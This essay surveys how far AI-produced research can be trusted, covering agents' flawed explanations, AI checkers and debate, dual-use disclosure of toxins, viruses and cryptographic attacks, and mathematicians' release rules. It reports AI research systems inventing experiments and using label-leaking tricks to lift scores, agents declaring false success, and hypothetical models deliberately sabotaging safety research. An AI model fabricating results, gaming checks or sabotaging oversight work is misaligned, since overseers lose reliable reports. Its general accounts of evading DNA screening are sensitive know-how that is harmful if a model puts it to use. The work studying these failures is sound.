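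Experiments with AI research agents show how a right-looking answer can come with a wrong explanation. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to study a simulated light detector in ice and find out whether the timing of the light could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives. Three of the five agents that received no hints calculated what share of each particle's light arrived in roughly the first quarter of that particle's own signal. At 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. These three agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst.

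Their own data showed the opposite. At 10 metres, 37% of a muon's light arrived in the first nanosecond (a billionth of a second), compared with 17% of an electron's. Electrons produced about eight times as much light, so their signals were more likely to include a few very late arrivals, which stretched the signal and made the rest of the light look early. At 25 metres the difference disappeared, with both figures at 51%, so anyone who had checked the method only at 10 metres would have wrongly trusted it at 25.

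Eulig found a wrong explanation behind a result that looked right in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini models. In one run, the agent correctly rejected a false statement that Eulig had planted, then defended its own method with claims that its tables contradicted. The study covers one simulation and one person judged the runs, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. Eulig recommends using an agent's explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent has not used, then testing the prediction. This exposed four of the seven cases, and the other three required a measure that physicists already knew to be sound.

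A reviewer who reads only the finished paper may be unable to find such errors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that extends published work in machine learning and writes a paper about the results. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few experiments, the system often invented some, and the review score improved. The developers told it not to invent data and gave it fuller records of the real results. This helped, but the final papers still described minor experiments that nobody had run. On one subject, the highest-scoring drafts contained more invented numbers and claims than the draft the developers chose.

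The system also found invalid ways to improve its results. In a task that required telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, it adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. Every batch contained only one of the two kinds, so the adjustment revealed part of the answer. Specialists would spot this immediately in the code, but someone who saw only the final score would think the method had improved.

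Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far skill at routine tasks carries over to research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of access to the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with hardly any help. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

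The agents' research was much worse than their engineering would have suggested. However, the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence no longer supported those claims. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

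### The dispute over checking and producing

People wouldn't need to trust a track record if checking results were much easier than producing them. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2022 that it usually is. He pointed out that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and that employers can judge work they couldn't do as quickly themselves. If research works the same way, people can hand much of alignment research to AI systems and concentrate on judging the results.

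John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that checking a result is not generally easier than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth has also used portable air conditioners as an example of how buyers miss serious faults. A machine with one hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm air leaks in through gaps to replace it. A second hose prevents this. Buyers feel cold air coming out of the machine and give it good reviews because they don't know what to look for.

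These examples differ in whether the checker has a complete list of what can go wrong. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, because its few rules cover every possible mistake. A proof assistant provides something similar for proofs. A smartphone buyer has no complete list, but most serious faults show up in use. Someone reviewing a claim about how a future AI system will behave may have no list of possible faults and no chance to discover them by using the system.

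Research papers fall in between. Reviewing a paper takes hours and writing one takes months, which supports Leike's claim, but the reviews are not very reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by enough to make a single acceptance strong evidence of a paper's quality.

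The same study offers some evidence that checking is easier than producing for AI systems. Each agent could ask another copy of the model to review its paper. Over about 15 rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The reviews also didn't lead the agents to fix the faults. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

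### AI-produced safety research

Trust matters most when AI systems do research on the safety of later AI systems. Suppose a model designs a test of whether its successor hides its intentions, and the test misses one kind of deception. The successor passes, and the developers let it design the test for the next model. The mistake could weaken the checks that people would have used to find it, which is worse than the wasted time that a mistake in an ordinary paper may cause. Under the rule for acting on unchecked results, a possible loss this large requires very high confidence in the result.

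In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted the work by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number on an agreed measure, and some is ordinary experimental science. Conceptual work, such as arguing about what a more capable system would do, is the hardest to evaluate because people have little to rely on except their own judgement of the argument. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could safely take over much of the experimental work first, then help people find better ways to evaluate the rest.

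The recent results fit this ordering fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which AI agents improved a method for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. An automatic score measured the agents' progress, and they did better than people in a limited comparison. One of the two papers that the original authors rejected also bears on safety, because it concerned how far developers can control a model's personality. In that case, no single number could show whether the agent had answered the question.

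*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents carry out a research project from idea to paper. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper arguing that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) can stop working on better-aligned models. A conference for AI-written research accepted it and 47 others out of 254 submissions. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses and gave it the highest of the four scores. The human reviewer and the other two AI reviewers thought it barely good enough and criticized its narrow scope.

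The conference also checked the paper's code, which makes the result more credible than the reviews alone would. If the paper is still wrong, developers might abandon a useful detector. A paper that wrongly endorsed a detector would be more dangerous, because developers might rely on the detector and stop looking for attacks it misses. Agents may be prone to wrongly endorsing detectors, since Trehan and Chopra found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures.

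Carlsmith also considers models that deliberately produce flawed safety research because they have their own aims. A good track record would offer little reassurance about such a model, because it could do honest work until it reached a problem where nobody would notice flaws. People would need evidence about the model itself, such as how it behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

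### AI help with checking

An AI system can make a result easier to check by showing people where to look. A reviewer who might miss a mistake on page 70 of a proof can often confirm it once someone points to the line. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it made fewer such false reports than the model alone.

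Debate extends this idea by having two models argue for different answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, while a less capable judge decides which is right. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on the debaters' honesty.

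Later the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had read something that the judge had not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did about as well alone. The judge of a difficult proof can usually read every page but can't follow the reasoning, so the encouraging results on stories hidden from the judge may not apply.

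Debate can also fail when an argument has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. If the judge examines one step at random, it has a 99.5% chance of being sound. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this problem in 2020, after finding that people in practice debates could use such arguments to defend wrong answers.

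AI checkers work better when they can examine more than the text. Eulig warns that debate and AI reviewers can endorse a coherent but wrong argument because they judge the reasoning an agent states. Eulig recommends pairing them with a test against real or simulated data. Miyai and colleagues want reviewers to have the code and raw results, which would let them notice if an experiment never took place. Mo cites a study of two AI research systems in which problems such as choosing favourable data were easy to overlook in the final paper, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them. A laboratory can publish this material with a result even if it keeps the model private.

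A laboratory can also measure how good a checker is by planting mistakes in work that experts know to be correct. If the checker finds 90 of 100 planted mistakes, it is probably useful for finding mistakes of the same kind. The laboratory should include some mistakes that have already fooled experts, because mistakes that are easy to invent may also be easy to find. But it can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has recognized, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well the checker would do on a result beyond human understanding.

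## Results that can be dangerous before anyone has verified them

Someone who wants to cause harm may need only a candidate result worth trying, whereas a mathematician wants to know that a proof is right before she builds on it. This matters for dual-use results, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a way of breaking a code helps both thieves and the people who design codes.

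Suppose a thief has a list of 300 suggested tricks for opening a common make of safe, and each has a 1% chance of working. A reviewer would call the list worthless, because about 99% of it is wrong. But if the tricks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a thief has a list of 300 unverified tricks for opening a safe, and each takes a minute, he can try them all in five hours. He doesn't need to know why a trick works, only whether the safe opens. The argument that unverified results are harmless overlooks such private trials. But if the safe locked itself for a day after every failed attempt, the list would take him most of a year. The danger of an unverified result therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to try.

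### Toxic molecules that nobody made

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that studies protection against chemical and biological weapons held a conference on how new technologies could be misused. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* recounts an invited talk there from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that designs drugs with AI. The speaker described how his team had adapted its software to propose nerve agents instead of medicines. In less than six hours the model produced about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

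The company never made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that the hazard is how easily the team redirected a drug-design model, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. That is true of the model, but the list's accuracy would matter to someone deciding whether to publish it. Even if 99% of the predictions were wrong, the list would still contain 400 poisons.

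Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company published their findings in 2022, but only in general terms. They wanted to warn other drug developers, few of whom had considered misuse, without giving anyone a recipe. The journal's reviewers could see the withheld details, so a few outsiders could check the work even though the public could not. The team also planned to restrict access to its software. It admitted that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to produce them again.

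Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon is still difficult. The security researcher Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that making even known chemical weapons takes expertise, materials and safe handling. A new one is harder to make because nobody has studied its properties.

How reassuring this is depends on who has the list. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes ordinary people, committed small groups and states. Ordinary people lack the skill to make such a molecule, while a state could develop its own data and models. Withholding the list probably makes the most difference to groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Publishing it would do little to help defenders, because hospitals can't prepare for 40,000 hypothetical poisons.

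### Viruses tested without an explanation

Biologists can test some designs directly even if nobody can say why they should work. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; work first made public in 2025) describes complete genomes that AI models wrote for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A single mutation can stop such a virus from working, so an expert can't reliably pick out the good designs by reading them. The team made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

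That is a success rate of about 5%. A mathematics journal would have no use for 300 proofs if only 16 were correct, because its referees would have to find those 16. Here the experiment identified the 16 that worked, just as a trial can show that a drug works when nobody can explain why. A person with harmful aims can also use a result without knowing why it works.

Doctors might one day use mixtures of the new viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. One such mixture quickly overcame strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original virus, while a mixture of its natural relatives could not. The team also chose a safe subject. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* notes that bacteriophages don't infect people and that the researchers left viral pathogens out of the models' training data.

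The 5% figure can't be assumed to hold for viruses that infect people. The team started from one of the smallest and best-studied viruses known, and had a skilled laboratory and a harmless bacterium to test it on. No experiment on bacteria could show how a virus would spread among people, and a would-be attacker would find that far harder to test than what these researchers tested.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

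To make a designed protein, a researcher usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that design software poses no risk in itself, because the risk appears only when someone produces the protein. If so, the order is a good place to stop misuse, provided the screening works.

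In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to generate altered versions of the poison ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and almost all of the potentially harmful ones passed the screening (The Tech, 2025). At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

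Following this advice, the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organizations for ten months to test the screening software and develop patches, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updated software is much better at detecting the altered proteins most likely to work like the natural ones, but his description does not rule out that some could still get through.

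The researchers did all this on computers, so nobody knew which of the altered proteins were poisonous. But a company doesn't need to make a protein to check whether its software flags the sequence, and it can fix the software on the assumption that some of the designs would work. Defenders could therefore act on an unverified danger with little effort.

Two years of secrecy also carried a risk, because the researchers had used open-source design software and someone else could have found the same weakness while most of the world was unaware of it. Secrecy was worthwhile because the companies that could fix the problem knew about it and were working on it. It would have been much harder to defend if the researchers had told no one.

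### Managed access to the data

Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to do with the data and code when publishing the work. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others feared that releasing it all would guide an attacker.

The researchers chose managed access, in which people can obtain hazardous material only after someone has reviewed their request. They sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were and gave them to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Applicants have to state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft provided an endowment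 to fund the arrangement. The non-profit can declassify material once the risk has fallen and, if it closes, can pass the material to another trusted organization.

Outsiders can still check the study under this system, but fewer can do so and it takes them longer. The system may also exclude capable people who have no well-known employer to vouch for them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) extends the idea from data to design tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants stricter controls on riskier tools, balanced against fair access for researchers.

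Nobody has settled how far such controls should reach. NTI's Jaime Yassif asks whether they should cover only data linked to human pathogens or broader sets of biological data too. Broader controls will more often hinder people working on cures. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how a proposed system would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, so a committee that took two weeks to approve each request would have taken longer than the design itself.

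### Chen's claim about lattices

In one case in cryptography, immediately publishing an unverified and potentially dangerous result worked well. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" replacements. Many of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and on a related problem called learning with errors. The problem is to find a list of numbers hidden in a set of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, a computer could find hundreds of hidden numbers with school algebra, but the small errors make that method fail.

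On 10 April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* online, before anyone had refereed it. Chen claimed that a quantum computer could solve some versions of learning with errors in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. With the best earlier methods, it grew exponentially.

Experts took the claim seriously. Scott Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* (2024) that it would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, although the attack didn't quite break the main lattice-based systems. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, the cryptographer Nigel Smart began working out what the attack would mean for schemes that the US standards agency NIST had already selected, most of which depend on learning with errors.

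On 18 April, eight days after making the paper's main claim, Chen added a note saying that the ninth step contained a bug he didn't know how to fix, so the claim no longer held. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the note, which says that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the bug that day.

Releasing the paper openly carried almost no risk, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack. Defenders had a lot to gain, since replacing encryption takes years and they would have needed as much warning as possible if the attack had worked. If Chen had shown the paper only to a few trusted colleagues, they might have missed the bug, and rumours of a broken standard might have circulated for months. The refutation came quickly because a claim that threatened most of post-quantum cryptography attracted readers immediately. An error in a more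 obscure paper might have gone unnoticed for years.

Even within lattice cryptography, some results carry no such danger. One of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 shows that finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard in the worst case, even if a rough answer is enough. This gives an attacker no new method, and OpenAI released it openly with a Lean proof.

### How Anthropic handled its attacks on encryption

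*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks found by Anthropic's Mythos model. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a new standard for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its supposed sender. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and Mythos found the weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, this reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

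The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still required the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, this would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe.

Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it. The AES attack was too slow to run, so people had to study the argument. Mythos had found it in a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The AES attack was safer than the HAWK attack because nobody could carry it out, not because it was harder to verify, so it doesn't support the harmlessness argument. If it had run in an hour, a thief could have tested it on his own key without understanding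 the proof.

The company told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and to industry. It also asked academics to confirm the results. On 28 July it published both papers and announced the HAWK attack on NIST's public mailing list. Greg Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, that the designers withdrew the scheme. No product used HAWK, so the warning came when it was easiest to act on.

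Anthropic took longer to disclose its next major finding. On 30 November it announced that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that "in theory, solves some of the math problems" behind two post-quantum standards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Three independent researchers told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack was completely impractical. It would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

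The company had again shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. But other researchers heard about the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and speculation spread that AI companies could break modern encryption. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been "little reason to keep it secret for so long", given that it threatened nobody's security.

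Anthropic did have one good reason to wait. It needed to test whether the method could become a practical attack on widely used systems, because it could not take the paper back if the answer was yes. Once it found that the method could not, further secrecy protected very little and allowed the rumours to grow. A company that believed them might have put off adopting post-quantum encryption. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* quotes a group of cryptographers who reviewed the finding and warned against such a delay, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. They expected others to improve the attack soon, and advised organizations to choose the highest security levels their applications can support, which defenders could start doing as soon as they had the advice.

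### Who can try a result and who can prepare for it

Whether to release a hazardous result depends on how easy it is to try, who is able to try it, and whether early notice helps defenders. Nobody could try Chen's attack and defenders needed years to prepare, so immediate publication was right. A small group with a laboratory might be able to make a new poison, and a list of candidates does little to help defenders, which favours withholding the list. The weakness in DNA screening was easy to exploit, but a few companies could repair it, so it made sense to tell them first.

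Anthropic has raised a harder case, in which a model finds a practical attack on encryption that people already use. Anyone with the method could test it on an ordinary computer, so labelling the result "unverified" would protect nobody. Banks, phone makers and governments everywhere would urgently need to know about the attack to defend themselves, but a secret shared that widely would soon leak. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing a cipher built into bank cards and cars would take much longer, and no repair could protect messages that a spy had already recorded.

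The laboratory could at least prove the danger was real without publishing the attack. Outside cryptographers could create new keys and challenge it to recover the secret parts. If it succeeded every time, they could tell the world to stop using the cipher. But rivals and criminals would also learn from the warning that an attack exists, and that may be enough to start them looking for it, just as a rumour was enough to start OpenAI working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

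## Conditions for releasing results that nobody understands yet

If a result is not dangerous, a laboratory still has to decide what to publish with it. The most detailed advice comes from AGMAI, the independent panel of nine academics, which issued its recommendations on 29 September 2026. It wrote them for mathematics, where a model can now produce a correct proof that nobody at the laboratory can explain.

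### How the advisory group arose

After the Fields medallists published their open letter in September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead created an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group's website. Three of its nine members, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are Fields medallists, and none of the nine accepts payment. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group may publish its advice and comment on matters OpenAI hasn't asked about, but will not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

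Hairer (2026) added in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. He conceded that nine people can't represent all mathematicians, that laboratories can ignore their advice, and that it would be naive to expect the companies not to use the group for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to release results properly could hardly complain when companies did it badly. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that if OpenAI had cared about academic standards, it could easily have hired academics to help meet them.

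Hairer was right to worry about publicity. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* said that OpenAI had formed the panel. Refusing payment does protect the group from the suspicion that it quietly takes money from AI companies. The Yale mathematician Sam Raskin complains that people who run mathematical institutions do so, which he calls "toxic", according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*.

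### Objecting to the tests but wanting the results

AGMAI asked mathematicians how a laboratory could release results responsibly and received over 600 replies. The question concerned one case, OpenAI's claim to have solved more than 100 unnamed problems. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, but a plurality may be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. The survey is therefore good evidence that other mathematicians share the nine members' views, but not that most do.

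The first recommendation is that laboratories stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. The next is that any laboratory with significant results release them as soon as possible. These positions are consistent. Archaeologists want amateurs to stop digging up ancient sites, but they also want anyone who has dug up a coin to report it, because hiding it adds to the damage.

Rules for handling the results risk making the testing look respectable. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) argued that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the group while ignoring its "central premise". The company still plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

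If a mathematician fully understands a machine's result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants it released in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Meta's October announcement was closer to this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems. Colleagues could question the human authors and, because the mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, try the same tool. AGMAI's other conditions apply to results that nobody understands.

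### The problem behind each condition

AGMAI wants laboratories to search the literature for ideas related to each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Scientific American reports that one of the ten proofs OpenAI published in August, on packing balls in high dimensions, depends on an argument that the mathematician Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. The August paper presented the argument as original, and Miller said this "points to research misconduct". Lean had accepted the proof, but proof assistants don't check citations. In the second round of First Proof, several AI solutions contained phrases copied line by line from an earlier paper that they didn't cite, according to Nature.

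Laboratories should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. Doing this once saves labour, because 40 specialists who each spend five hours working through the same bad prose lose 200 hours between them. The group also encourages laboratories to publish the model's original output, so that readers can see what changed in the rewriting.

The papers should go into repositories that no AI laboratory controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier and a record of later changes, so that anyone who cites a theorem can check whether its proof has changed since. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment, so that they can warn each other about gaps. It asks companies not to use the releases to market their models.

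For each result, the laboratory should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how the model came to work on that problem. OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours about a rival, and disclosing this at the time of the announcement might have prevented some of the dispute over credit.

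The group wants laboratories to formalize proofs as far as possible and to supply the statement in a separate file that can be used by comparator, the program that guards against altered statements. It also suggests providing data that link each part of the written proof to the matching code. These links would have helped readers of the Navier–Stokes paper, whose text and code did not correspond. If formalization would take too long, the laboratory can publish first and state what is missing, for example that the code assumes some standard results.

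A laboratory that releases many results at once should report how it chose the problems and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. Without the number of failures, nobody can estimate how many errors its checks missed.

Finally, the laboratory should pay for people to work on understanding the results it releases, with more money for more important and complex results. AGMAI recommends that existing non-profit institutions distribute the money. A company that chose the projects itself could favour the theorems that make its model look best, and it would gain influence over what mathematicians study.

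In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician uses MRI scans as an example of what understanding can lead to. Scans once took half an hour or more, and most children needed sedation to get through them. In the mid-2000s, researchers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements, which made scans much quicker. They had to combine ideas from several areas of mathematics and ask the right question, and a list of true theorems would not have been enough for either.

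### What OpenAI did in October

OpenAI consulted AGMAI before releasing its 722 manuscripts and said that it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of the recommendations only in part:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Not followed |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released 15 days after the company announced them |
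| Cite earlier work | Uneven, with a promise to improve |
| Write readable papers | Uneven, with a promise to improve |
| Use an independent repository | The company's own GitHub page, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Name the model | Not followed |
| Publish prompts and summarized reasoning | Reasoning summaries for ten families, but few or no prompts, depending on the account |
| Give time and cost for each result | Only an average |
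| Formalize proofs and state what is missing | About 42% formalized, with more to follow |
| Report failures and how problems were chosen | Only the approximate number of problems attempted |
| Fund human understanding through independent bodies | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and programmes |

Most of the missing items would have been easy to provide. Formalizing hundreds of proofs takes a great deal of computing, but OpenAI already had the prompts, the computing records and the list of failures. The company may have feared that competitors would learn too much from these about an unreleased model. That concern is commercially understandable, but it is unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics.

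The choice of GitHub matters less as long as OpenAI maintains its page properly, but OpenAI could delete the page or rewrite its history. GitHub also belongs to Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. According to Engadget, OpenAI said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

### The case against withholding

While a laboratory withholds a proof, other people keep looking for one. Suppose a model had solved 100 problems, and a different pair of mathematicians was working half-time on each. For each month of delay, 100 months of work, or just over eight years, would go into problems the model had already solved. Some of that work would lead to new methods, but the mathematicians might have chosen other problems if they had known about the proofs.

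According to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*, OpenAI's model proved a conjecture that Jake Boggan had worked on for 24 years. The news was painful, but if the proof had been kept private, he would still have spent those years on the conjecture and might have spent another.

Withholding results also gives the laboratory's own staff an advantage, because they can build on theorems that nobody else has seen. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports AGMAI's warning that research on private models could create a two-tier system in which laboratories advance faster than everyone else. There was already a gap in the first round of First Proof, where private efforts did so much better than public models that Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* called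 the difference a "glaring chasm".

Publishing the proofs only partly closes this gap, because outsiders still don't have access to the model. The organizers of First Proof's second round were stricter and declined offers to test internal models. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said that a public service for mathematicians should test public systems, according to Harvard FAS. But the decision also meant that nobody could see how far the private models had got, as the Cambridge mathematician Kevin Barreto pointed out to Nature.

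Secrecy would also conflict with one of the values in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The declaration states that an argument may be extremely long or difficult, but that understanding it should not, in principle, require proprietary knowledge or equipment.

### The case against releasing quickly

Releasing results quickly shifts work from the laboratory to everyone else. Terence Tao fears that mass releases could harm mathematics, because even a correct proof is hard to learn from if the company has written it up hastily and obscurely. After First Proof's first round, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American he was worried that large numbers of subtly wrong proofs could overwhelm the people able to check them. He said that institutions "are not adapting to what's coming down the line".

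Companies also have commercial reasons to release results quickly. The Leiden working group objects to announcements by press release or blog post, which companies time to suit the market and publish before mathematicians can evaluate the work. Such announcements tend to exaggerate the machine's part and leave out the earlier human work that made the result possible.

The effect on students is harder to judge. A doctoral student who is a month from finishing a proof would be better off if the laboratory kept its own version private until she had published. A student about to spend four years on the same problem would be much better off knowing about the result today. The laboratory usually can't tell which kind of student is working on the problem, and a general policy of secrecy protects the first kind by harming the second.

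Universities can do more for the first student than the laboratory can. The mathematicians at the October summit reported by Harvard CMSA want departments to value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. They also suggest that departments might, for now, accept research statements that don't mention future plans. If hiring committees follow this advice, students could still have careers even if an AI system proves their results first.

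Most of these objections concern how a company releases results, and following AGMAI's conditions would resolve several of them. A laboratory could publish readable papers in an independent repository without a press release. The volume of results is a harder problem, because researchers would need years to absorb 722 papers, even if all of them were excellent.

### Other ways to release results

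In May 2026, OpenAI used a slower method for a disproof that an unreleased model had found during testing. The model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the model showed that it can grow faster than he thought.

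Experts verified the argument before the announcement, so other mathematicians did not have to wonder during the first week whether it was true. OpenAI said in August that the argument had already inspired further work. Expert verification before release suits a single famous result, for which a company can easily find willing experts. Doing the same for 372 families of results would take years or hundreds of reviewers.

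The ten results of August came with Lean proofs, which a company can produce in larger numbers. According to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, OpenAI also issued a statement about its "responsibility to the mathematical community", acknowledging concerns about attribution and accountability. Miller's complaint concerned one of those ten results, so a rule that laboratories publish only verified results would not have made anyone cite Miller's paper, though it would have kept the three withdrawn October manuscripts out of circulation.

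Levent Alpöge took the method further in November by publishing Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis without a readable proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same. Sutherland expects mathematicians to spend years finding out how to apply the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and that he promised to write the argument up properly once he understood it. Publishing the code first and the explanation later is reasonable for a result this important. If a laboratory did the same with hundreds of minor theorems, most would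 probably never get a readable version.

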